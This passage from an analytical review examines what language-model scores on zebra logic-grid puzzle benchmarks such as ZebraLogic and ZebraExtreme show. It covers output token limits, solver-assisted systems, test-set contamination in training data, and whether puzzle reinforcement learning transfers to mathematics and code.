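Some of the increase is luck. A program that filled in 128 random grids per puzzle, using each value once, would solve about 81% of the small puzzles this way and 26% of the whole test. But luck doesn't explain GPT-4o's gains on the medium puzzles, where it rose from 19.6% to 92.9%, or the large ones, where it rose from 2.5% to 49.0%. On extra-large puzzles it reached only 7.0%.

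Without the oracle, extra samples helped much less. Choosing the grid whose cells agreed best with the other samples gave 38.0% with 32 samples and 37.6% with 128. Choosing with a separate model trained to rate answers did worse, at 33.9%. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for mistakes in its answer, the score rose to 33.0%, then fell to 32.1% after a second request.

For zebra puzzles, though, the oracle can be a program that checks each grid against the clues. It doesn't need the solution, because only one grid fits all the clues. GPT-4o often produced a correct grid among its samples but lacked a reliable way to identify it.

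Longer reasoning worked better. OpenAI hides o1-preview's reasoning from users but reports its length, which averaged 5,346 tokens per puzzle, compared with 544 tokens of visible reasoning for GPT-4o. On puzzles with fewer than 20 Z3 conflicts, o1-preview used about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the number of tokens no longer rose in proportion. At 400 tokens each, the 84 or so conflicts of a typical extra-large puzzle would take about 33,000 tokens, six times o1-preview's average.

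Lin and colleagues suggest that o1-preview may have reached the most reasoning it can do at its size. An output limit, or a tendency to stop learned in training, would produce the same plateau.

They also looked for signs of backtracking. Some of the summaries that ChatGPT displays of o1's hidden reasoning describe finding a contradiction and returning to the clues. This suggests that o1 tests assumptions and withdraws them, but a summary is weak evidence of how it chooses what to try next. The explanations that o1 gives with its answers are even less informative. For large puzzles, they often skip steps, for example by placing Bob in house 3 after ruling out houses 1, 4 and 5 without mentioning house 2.

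### Was the limit inherent?

Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that the decline persists with larger models and more computation, "suggesting inherent constraints in current LLM reasoning capabilities". They are more hopeful in their introduction, where they attribute the decline to too little computation at the time of answering and recommend training models to reason step by step. New training should leave the extra-large puzzles mostly unsolved if the abstract is right, but should raise scores without any change to the network's design if the introduction is right.

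Scores on ZebraLogic rose within months. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that can answer with or without a "thinking" stage. The model solved 80.3% of the puzzles with thinking and 37.7% without. Its parameters were the same both times, so the gap of about 43 points comes from the thinking stage.

Alibaba's Qwen team then retrained the non-thinking version. Willison (2025), in *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*, dates the release to 21 July 2025 and describes the model as exclusively non-reasoning. Qwen reports that the retrained model solves 95.0% of the puzzles and that a much smaller model improved in the same way.

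| Parameters | Earlier version without thinking | Retrained version without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| 235 billion | 37.7% | 95.0% |

The retrained 4-billion-parameter model solves more than twice as many puzzles as Llama-3.1-405B with about a hundredth of the parameters. The failures of early 2025 were therefore largely due to particular training recipes rather than the transformer architecture.

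A model run "without thinking" has no separate thinking stage, but it can still work through a puzzle in its answer, and Qwen recommends allowing 16,384 tokens for that. The retrained models may simply write longer solutions. They may also have seen zebra puzzles in training, which would make the score weaker evidence of general reasoning. In either case, the score would still be evidence against a fixed limit, unless the models had memorised the answers to the test.

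*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one such recipe, for a later Alibaba model that reads images as well as text. The developers used reinforcement learning on about 30,000 problems whose answers a program can check, including problems in mathematics, code and logical reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the developers dropped any problem it solved more than 90% of the time.

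The benchmark-tracking site LLM Stats lists the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B first on ZebraLogic, with 97.3%, followed by Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking, with 95.5%. Qwen's technical report doesn't include ZebraLogic among its text benchmarks, so it gives neither the 97.3% score nor the settings used to get it. The report's usual limit for thinking models is 32,768 output tokens, but the limit is 81,920 for two mathematics tests and one coding test.

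An overall score of 97.3% puts a floor under the result for the hardest group. Even if the model solved every other puzzle, it must have solved at least

(97.3 − 80) / 20 ≈ 87%

of the extra-large ones. For the retrained 235-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 75%. The best result for this group in early 2025 was o1's 42.5%.

LLM Stats lists none of the frontier models of 2026. The official ZebraLogic leaderboard is even more out of date. When Skaisgiris and colleagues checked it in June 2026, the top entry was OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, with 91.7%. Newer scores would add little information anyway, because a model that scores 97.3% misses only 27 puzzles.

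Some of the remaining puzzles may also have more than one defensible answer. Skaisgiris and colleagues describe one with two houses, where each resident has a pet (a cat or a dog) and also keeps an animal (a cat or a horse). One clue places the pop fan directly left of "the person who has a cat", which the official solution takes to mean the pet. The other reading gives a complete grid that fits all five clues, with the pets and animals swapped between the houses, although Skaisgiris and colleagues conclude that this reading is contradictory. A model that gave this grid would be marked wrong despite making no logical mistake.

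*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (September 2026) still cites the drop in accuracy that Lin and colleagues found in early 2025 as a sign that these puzzles remain hard "even for strong modern LLMs". The drop was real for the models they tested. To attribute it to the architecture, they would have had to vary the training and the output length and find that the failures remained. They varied the number of parameters, the number of samples and the prompts, but they could not change the training of the finished models they tested.

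Accuracy still falls as puzzles get larger. A model with a fixed output limit must eventually fail if larger puzzles keep requiring more written steps. But the puzzle size at which accuracy falls has increased greatly, so a steep drop in one set of models doesn't show where a permanent limit lies.

### When the output limit ends the answer

Skaisgiris and colleagues also ran newer models on ZebraLogic, and one of their results seems to show that extra reasoning hurts performance. They compared the "instruct" version of Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model, which answers directly, with the "thinking" version, which reasons at length first. Each could output at most 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning.

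| Size group | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Medium | 85.7% | 7.9% |
| Large | 48.0% | 0% |
| Extra-large | 6.0% | 0% |
| All | 66.1% | 27.5% |

The pattern is the same for the 30-billion-parameter versions, where the instruct model scores 70.9% and the thinking model scores 35.5%. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning leads the thinking models to dwell on irrelevant details and become confused.

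The output limit is a more likely explanation. On the same benchmark, o1-preview's hidden reasoning alone averaged 5,346 tokens. Qwen allows its own large thinking model 81,920 tokens on reasoning tests, 20 times the limit here. A thinking model that reaches the limit before it finishes reasoning never writes a grid, so it scores zero for the puzzle even if its reasoning was correct up to that point.

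Cell accuracy supports this explanation. The small thinking model got 13.5% of all cells right, and the puzzles it solved completely contain roughly that share of the cells, so its failed puzzles contributed almost no correct cells. If it had written down wrong grids for those puzzles, it would still have gotten many cells right by chance, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time with four houses and a sixth of the time with six. The 30-billion-parameter thinking model's cell accuracy of 19.1% also fits this explanation.

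The token limit probably lowered the instruct model's score too. Skaisgiris and colleagues measured 66.1%, compared with 80.2% in Qwen's own test. Other settings may also have differed, but Qwen recommends 16,384 tokens for the larger instruct model, four times the limit.

Skaisgiris and colleagues took the output limit from the earlier ZebraLogic evaluation, where it did little harm to models like GPT-4o that wrote about 500 tokens. The limit is poorly suited to comparing models that write short answers with models that write long ones. An experimenter can detect the problem by counting the outputs that end at the limit, then rerunning those puzzles with a higher one. If the thinking model still failed after finishing its reasoning, confusion would be a better explanation than the limit.

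### Leaving the search to a solver

A language model can also avoid searching altogether by translating the clues for a program that does it. Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025), in *Logic.py*, built a system of this kind around Llama 3.1 70B. It works as follows:

1. The model defines what a solution looks like in a small language based on Python. For example, each house has a name from a given list, and no two houses share one.
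2. It writes a function that accepts a grid only if every clue is true. For "Bob uses a Xiaomi phone", the function takes the house whose resident is Bob and requires its phone to be a Xiaomi.
3. A program translates this into C, adds a false claim at the end, and passes everything to CBMC, a tool that looks for bugs in C programs.
4. CBMC tries to show that a run of the program can reach the false claim. It can do this only by finding a grid that satisfies all the clues, and that grid is the answer.

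If the model's code has a syntax error or the translated clues contradict one another, the system restarts from step 1 without telling the model what went wrong.

Llama 3.1 70B solves 24.9% of ZebraLogic by itself and 91.4% with this system. On the 720 puzzles that Kesseli and colleagues define as harder, its score rises from 6.0% to 88.9%. The model itself is unchanged, but Kesseli and colleagues point out that it now needs only to reason about the clues and no longer has to search for a grid that fits them.

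NeuralExactCover, developed by Skaisgiris and colleagues, uses a solver for exact cover problems. In such a problem, the solver chooses from a list of options so that every required item appears in exactly one chosen option. For a zebra puzzle, the items are the cells and the clues, and a clue's options are the ways it can be true. In the puzzle about Ali, Rose and Randy, "the orange-juice drinker is immediately left of the coffee drinker" has two options, with juice and coffee in positions 1 and 2 or in positions 2 and 3. The solver picks one option for each clue, and the choices must agree on where each value goes.

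The language model first rewrites the puzzle so that each value is labeled with its category, such as "pet" for "cat". It then writes one function call for each clue. A correct translation has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none or more than one, the system prompts the model to revise its calls. This check misses mistranslations that produce a single wrong grid.

With Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the system solves 97.9% of ZebraLogic. Skaisgiris and colleagues examined the 21 failures:

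| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The model omitted its reasoning and all the function calls | 6 |
| The model left out a call or wrote a wrong one | 10 |
| A clue was ambiguous | 2 |
| The program lost part of a correct solution when converting it back | 3 |

The solver's search caused none of them. The system's score therefore measures how reliably the model turns English clues into function calls, and gives no evidence that the model can search.

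Qwen's 1.7-billion-parameter model solves 44.6% of the puzzles by itself but only 28.1% with NeuralExactCover, because it often fails to produce usable calls to the solver. At 4 billion parameters, using the system raises the score from 52.7% to 84.9%.

Translation can also give inconsistent results despite high scores. *The Bicameral Model*, which uses the Z3 solver to produce answers, reports that its ZebraLogic scores vary by 6.7 points around their average across runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.9 points on puzzles from its own generator.

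Anyone publishing a score should therefore say whether the model could use a solver or run code. Handing puzzles to a solver is sensible if the goal is to get them solved, but the solver then does the searching, so the score doesn't test whether the transformer has learned to search.

### Puzzles with up to 80 cells

Skaisgiris and colleagues made ZebraExtreme because ZebraLogic had become too easy for systems like theirs. Its 400 puzzles range from seven houses with five attributes to eight houses with ten attributes. The team tested language models with 20 to 30 billion parameters and raised the output limit to 30,720 tokens for these puzzles. The table shows puzzle accuracy for these models and for the feedback version of NeuralExactCover.

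| Language model | Alone | With Logic.py | With NeuralExactCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.5% | 6.0% | 46.75% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 1.25% | 11.5% | 60.25% |
| Magistral Small | 0% | 9.75% | 53.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 | no result | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 36.5% | 84.75% |

Devstral has no score of its own because of an error in reading its output. The other models solved almost nothing alone, but gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached the output limit on every puzzle before giving an answer. Its 0% score shows that it needed more than 30,720 tokens or reasoned inefficiently, but doesn't show whether it would eventually have solved the puzzles. Qwen's thinking model probably had the same problem, since it got only 1.8% of cells right, far below the roughly 13% expected from random guessing. These models are small by current standards, so the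 scores don't show how a frontier model would do.

The solver-assisted runs give further evidence about output limits. With NeuralExactCover but no feedback, Qwen's thinking model solved none of the extra-large ZebraLogic puzzles but 66.7% of the easier group in ZebraExtreme, where the puzzles are larger. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures are 8% and 86.25%. A limit of 4,096 tokens on the first set and 30,720 on the second can explain why the models did better on larger puzzles, which confusion can't easily explain. However, the paper's main text says the 4,096-token limit applied to all the ZebraLogic runs, while an appendix exempts those that use a solver.

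Differences between the language models in the last column come mostly from how they translate the clues, since they all use the same solver. The gap between the two solver-assisted systems is harder to interpret because they use different solvers and different target languages for the clues. NeuralExactCover also counts a puzzle as unsolved if its solver hasn't finished after 120 seconds, so some failures on grids this large may be timeouts. Skaisgiris and colleagues analysed individual failures only for ZebraLogic.

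## Deciding what a puzzle score supports

If a model solves most of a set of zebra puzzles, a reader may draw any of three increasingly broad conclusions: that it can solve zebra puzzles in general, that it reasons well, or that it would be good at work that involves planning. Each conclusion needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model solves these puzzles | Grids checked by a program, and a statement of any help the model had |
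| It solves new puzzles of this kind | Puzzles that were not in its training data, including shifted tests |
| Puzzle training makes it reason better in other domains | The same model trained with and without puzzles, then tested on something else |
| It is capable at real work | Results on the work itself |

### Test puzzles in the training data

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusual among general models because its training data is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched this data for ZebraLogic puzzles. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content. For each test puzzle, they then checked the ten training texts with the most similar lists for copies. At least 49.5% of the test puzzles appeared word for word in the reinforcement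 learning data. For puzzles four-by-four or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

The leak probably raised Olmo's score less than its size suggests. The model solved 18% of ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the puzzles in the data for the middle stage, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning and the second to the leaked puzzles. Even if the leak caused all of the second rise, it added only 4.5 points. One likely reason the effect was small is that reinforcement learning doesn't show the model the solution. The model is rewarded only when it produces the right grid itself, which it seldom does on large puzzles.

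To measure more directly how training on test puzzles affects scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of ZebraLogic, using worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. In other runs they disguised the puzzles by paraphrasing them, reordering the clues or replacing whole categories, such as colours with shapes. They used ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, as a control.

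| Fine-tuning data | Half used in training | Other half | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Reordered and paraphrased | 38.0% | 36.0% | 49.4% |
| Reordered, new categories | 36.0% | 36.8% | 50.7% |
| All three changes | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| Similar texts that are not copies | – | 22.9% | not tested |

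Fine-tuning on exact copies of some benchmark puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on those puzzles and by 6.5 points on the others, while the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model improves on the rest of the benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

For ZebraLogic, the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Many puzzles in the "other half" were not new to Olmo, because about half of the benchmark had already been in its reinforcement learning data. A flat score on science questions also doesn't show whether the model got better at other logic problems. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their standard errors of about 1.5 points fit a test of 1,000 puzzles, but each half has 500, so the standard errors could be as high as about 2.2 points. The gain of 6.5 points is still probably real, but the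 5-point gap between the halves could be chance. The experiment therefore can't distinguish remembering particular puzzles from getting better at zebra puzzles.

The disguised puzzles barely helped, and those with all three changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. This is odd if the model was learning the logic, because the changes leave the logic intact. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes carried over into the worked solutions and made them too different from what the test requires. On MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries, rewritten versions raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, as much as exact copies did, so the ZebraLogic result may not hold for other tests. The fall to 22.9% is also surprising, because the similar texts were mostly easy zebra puzzles. They may have taught the model to write solutions that are too short for hard puzzles.

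A model that improves on unfamiliar zebra puzzles after practising on others has learned something real. Shah and colleagues trained their network this way. The improvement misleads only readers who treat ZebraLogic as a sample of reasoning in general, because practice on zebra puzzles will make a model look better at reasoning than it is.

Test puzzles can also reach a model through someone else's dataset. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents a training set of 35 kinds of puzzle. The team generated 33 kinds themselves but took the zebra puzzles from ZebraLogic, which they list as a benchmark with no training data. They found no overlap between the data they generated and the test sets of the benchmarks they used, but that check doesn't cover the zebra puzzles. Anyone who trains on this set and then reports a ZebraLogic score should first check the training data for copies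 of the test puzzles, or generate a new test.

### Does puzzle training help with mathematics and code?

*RLVE* (2025), which introduces 400 training tasks, argues for training language models on problems that ordinary programs already solve. A sorting program will always beat a language model at sorting, but a model that sorts a list by hand practises reasoning it could use elsewhere. Even a brute-force solution can involve dividing up a problem, checking results and backtracking. According to *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), earlier work on training with games seldom investigated whether such practice carries over to other tasks.

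Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning, with a program that gives each answer a reward *R*. For a group of answers to the same puzzle, a common version of the method calculates

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

and makes an answer more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. The difficulty therefore has to suit the model. Liu and colleagues dropped eight of their 35 tasks for a 7-billion-parameter model because it never learned to solve any of them.

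The next table shows their results on three mathematics tests. The models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and their only reinforcement learning was on puzzles. The table also includes Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.3% | 64.6% | 30.0% |
| 7B after puzzle training | 10.0% | 71.8% | 55.0% |
| 7B instruction-tuned by Qwen | 6.3% | 76.4% | 52.5% |
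| 32B base | 4.5% | 68.6% | 45.0% |
| 32B after puzzle training | 19.6% | 82.0% | 57.5% |
| 32B instruction-tuned by Qwen | 10.0% | 82.2% | 57.5% |

Liu and colleagues take the gains over the base models as evidence that logical reasoning transfers to mathematics. But a base model has had little training in following instructions, so almost any reinforcement learning may help it finish an answer and format it correctly.

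In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) show how large this effect can be by training Qwen2.5-7B on one subject at a time. The base model scored 0.27% on ZebraLogic, and training on logic-grid puzzles from another source raised this to 34.60%. Training on code alone raised it to 31.24%, so most of the apparent gain from puzzle training didn't require puzzles. The instruction-tuned version, which already gave usable answers, started at 31.50% and reached 36.20% after grid-puzzle training.

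A fairer test compares two models trained with reinforcement learning, with puzzles added for only one. Liu and colleagues did this with the 32-billion-parameter base model, training both models for the same number of steps.

| Test | Mathematics and code | With puzzles added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 18.5% | 28.6% | +10.1 |
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 58.6% | 65.0% | +6.4 |
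| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2% | 57.5% | +2.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.5% | 35.8% | +1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 39.5% | 40.7% | +1.2 |

The largest gain is on a benchmark that supplied some of the ideas for the training puzzles. AIME has 30 problems, so the 1.3-point difference there is less than half a problem. These small differences come from single training runs and could easily be noise.

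The same comparison offers a better argument for transfer. Because the number of training steps was fixed, adding puzzles meant training on less mathematics. If the program drew examples in proportion to the size of each set, the model with puzzles saw about 28% fewer mathematics problems, yet its mathematics score didn't fall. In a smaller experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, half of the training data was puzzles, and the model still kept up with one trained only on mathematics. Puzzles may therefore be able to replace some mathematics practice. An experimenter could test this by removing the puzzles and checking whether the smaller amount of mathematics is enough on its own.

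### Gains, failures and missing controls

*Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains outside puzzles. The team built generators and checkers for 36 kinds of puzzle and added the puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a model with 200 billion parameters, which then scored higher on AIME and GPQA. But according to the project page, both training stages of their own 32-billion-parameter model also included mathematics problems, so we can't tell from its mathematics scores what the puzzles contributed.

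Training on puzzles can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on logic-grid puzzles, its score on the number game Countdown fell from 24.35% to 2.47%. The score rose at first and then dropped, and they suspect that the grid puzzles' fixed format made the model less flexible. Training on another kind of logic puzzle, in which each speaker always lies or always tells the truth, raised the base model's score from 56.4% to 68.4% on MATH 500 and from three to six of the 30 AIME problems, although a base model's gains may again be partly due to format.

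Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found the same mixture of results with *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 task generators. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category of tasks and tested it on others. Training on games raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6% but lowered the score on visual pattern puzzles by about two points. Training on logic raised the score on graph problems by nine points and slightly lowered the score on games. All of these tests come from the same library as the training tasks, so the model may have improved partly by getting used to the library's prompts and answer formats. They also tested some models on outside mathematics benchmarks, but they had trained those models on mathematics.

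Papers also differ in what they count as "another domain". Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, train a model to write programs for constraint solvers and report improvements on out-of-domain tasks, but those tasks are puzzles from Enigmata. The result supports a useful claim about translating unfamiliar puzzles for a solver, but not claims about mathematics or reasoning without a solver.

### When random rewards work too

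A gain on a mathematics benchmark can be misleading even when the training contained no mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in which random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of the 29.1-point gain did not come from learning better mathematics from the rewards.

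One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained and tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or Olmo. Contamination may not fully explain the gains, though. Other researchers attribute them to a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens tendencies the model already has, or to the strength of the model, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

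This matters for puzzle training because much of the evidence comes from Qwen models and older mathematics tests. The experiments above used general Qwen2.5 models rather than the mathematics version, so the random-reward result doesn't refute them. But in the outside test by Stojanovski and colleagues, the same kind of training raised the MATH score by 9.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, which closely fits the pattern. A puzzle experiment could control for this by giving a second model random rewards on the same puzzles and testing both on mathematics problems written after the models were trained.

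### Puzzle training without added mathematics

The cleanest test so far uses an Olmo 3 model instead of Qwen. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) further trained the 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics problems. The model first learned to imitate correct solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model, then was trained by reinforcement learning. One version of the reinforcement learning also gave a bonus to correct answers whose reasoning was unusual. The table shows the average accuracy of a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

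| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| With the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

The rise from 16% to 36% on very hard mathematics is the headline result, and Maniparambil and colleagues argue that it shows an expanded set of problems the model can solve at all. It doesn't make the model reliable, since a single attempt still succeeds only 3.2% of the time. A modest change in how the successes are spread can produce a large change over 32 attempts. If a model had a 1.5% chance on every problem, it would solve

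1 − 0.985^32 ≈ 38%

of them at least once. The starting model has the same average accuracy but solves only 16%, because its successes are concentrated on a few problems. Puzzle training spread them more widely and roughly doubled the average.

Imitation accounts for 17.6 of the 20.2 points that the version without the bonus gained on AIME 2025. The starting model wrote very little reasoning on mathematics problems, and after imitation it wrote several times as many steps. The gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model's long reasoning, whatever the subject. Training a control model to imitate equally long DeepSeek solutions to non-puzzle problems would show how much the puzzles matter.

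Maniparambil and colleagues also used a classifier to label passages of the model's written reasoning as calculating, checking, backtracking and so on. During ordinary reinforcement learning, puzzle scores rose while the model wrote out less search. Backtracking and tentative guesses fell by 95% to 98% on the training puzzles and by 70% to 80% on hard mathematics. The model probably became good enough at the puzzles to choose a workable approach at the start.

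The bonus restored much of the backtracking, and accuracy over 32 attempts rose by seven points, but it is unclear whether the backtracking caused the gain. On the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, 24 attempts succeeded, and only three of those contained a pattern that indicates guessing and going back. These patterns were still more common in successes than in failures.

Maniparambil and colleagues point out that earlier puzzle-only experiments, including *Logic-RL*, mainly measured single attempts on easier tests. Their own results come from one starting model and one family of training methods. Together with the SynLogic comparison, these results make some transfer to mathematics plausible. The evidence for transfer to code is a gain of about one point, and it is unclear how much of the benefit is specific to puzzles.

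### Rankings that agree

Lin and colleagues give a different reason to take zebra puzzles seriously. They observe that models rank in much the same order on ZebraLogic as on MATH and LiveCodeBench, and infer that logical reasoning is "highly correlated" with performance on other reasoning tasks. They don't give a correlation coefficient with this claim.

Such agreement is unsurprising, because a developer who makes a model larger, trains it on better data and teaches it to reason at length will usually raise all three scores. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models, and found that scores on tests of the same type of reasoning tend to rise and fall together. It also found that scores often drop again on a harder new benchmark, perhaps because of its difficulty or because the older tests were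 contaminated.

Because of the correlation, a new general model's ZebraLogic score is a reasonable guide to where it will rank in mathematics, provided nobody has trained it specifically on zebra puzzles. But the correlation doesn't show that raising the zebra score would raise the others. Experiments that change only the training test this more directly. Fine-tuning Olmo on ZebraLogic raised its zebra score but did not change its science score. Training Qwen on grid puzzles raised its zebra score but reduced its Countdown score to nearly zero.

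Specialised training also makes the prediction unreliable. Shah and colleagues' network does very well on its own zebra puzzles, but its coded vocabulary can't express a mathematics problem.

### What the puzzles leave out

Lin and colleagues suggest that logic-grid puzzles involve skills that matter in planning, scheduling and allocating resources. Suppose a hospital manager must assign five nurses to five shifts. A zebra puzzle version of this task would have a list of true clues and exactly one rota that fits them. The manager's actual job differs in several ways.

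- The information is incomplete and uncertain. One nurse may be ill tomorrow, and another hasn't replied.
- Someone has to choose the goal. If two requests conflict, no rota satisfies everyone, and the manager must decide whether fairness, cost or experience matters most.
- Much of the relevant knowledge isn't in the instructions. Nobody may have written down that a nurse who finishes a night shift at seven shouldn't start a day shift at eight.
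- The manager may have to invent a strategy, such as splitting a shift or borrowing someone from another ward.

A zebra puzzle tests none of this. Adding houses or clues makes the deduction harder but doesn't introduce any of the missing parts, so a perfect score on eight-by-eight grids would be no better evidence on these points than a perfect score on small ones.

The transfer experiments don't show whether puzzle training helps with real work either. AIME, MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench all consist of complete questions with known answers. Higher scores on them after puzzle training would support a claim about other reasoning tests, but a claim about work would need results from actual rotas, software projects or experiments.

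### Why use puzzles anyway?

Lin and colleagues chose logic-grid puzzles to separate reasoning from knowledge of a subject, so the puzzles leave things out on purpose. If a model produces a bad hospital rota, it may have misunderstood the staffing rules, known too little about hospitals or made a mistake in deduction. A wrong answer to a clearly worded zebra puzzle has fewer possible causes, especially if the clues are in code.

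Exact checking is another advantage, but only if the checker is correct. When *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reused Enigmata, the checkers for two puzzle families accepted only one stored solution, although others were valid, and the crosswords contained made-up filler letters. Zebra puzzles are less vulnerable because only one grid should fit the clues. But Li and colleagues trained on grid puzzles that came without solutions, so they used DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy puzzles as the standard. Wherever R1 was wrong, a model would have been penalised for a correct answer.

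With a small network, the experimenter can also know every training example. The Olmo leak was discovered only because Olmo's developers had published their data, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against assuming that Olmo is unusually contaminated. For general models, a tester can partly make up for not knowing the training data by using a generator to make new puzzles after training has finished. These won't be copies of training examples, although the model may still have been trained on similar ones.

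Researchers can control a puzzle's difficulty, so they can find where a method stops working and change one feature at a time. A set of real scheduling problems would vary in length, wording, subject and difficulty all at once.

Finally, a toy problem can show that something is possible. One network that learns multi-step deduction from next-token prediction refutes the claim that no network can. A failure is much less informative, because another training method may succeed. For example, a network trained in solver order solved most of the Sudokus that a network trained in random order could not.

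### Reading one claim

Shah and colleagues' 42-million-parameter model solves 92% of zebra puzzles, but the clues are in code and the puzzles never require a guess. The table sorts the conclusions a reader might draw.

| Conclusion | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A small transformer can learn to solve most new puzzles from this generator | Established | The score is for held-out puzzles, and other groups trained similar networks that solve about 80% even without solver order |
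| Next-token training doesn't always prevent a network from learning multi-step deduction | Established | One success is enough, and memorised answers can't explain correct solutions to large new grids |
| Solver order makes zebra puzzles easier to learn | Suggested | It beats a fixed order by 12 points, but Shah and colleagues give one result for each |
| The network works by eliminating candidates | Suggested | The internal evidence comes from Sudoku networks |
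| It solves most six-by-six puzzles | Untested in the published results | The overall score averages over 16 sizes |
| It can recover from a wrong guess | Untested | The puzzles never require a guess, and the answer format has no way to withdraw one |
| It can solve puzzles with a different mix of clues | Untested | The test puzzles come from the training generator |
| It can solve zebra puzzles in English | Untested | The network reads only coded clues |
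| Training on zebra puzzles improves reasoning elsewhere | Untested | The network has no other task, and the transfer experiments use much larger models that already know language and mathematics |
| The same method would work on real planning problems | Untested | It needs a solver to order the training answers, and many real problems have none |
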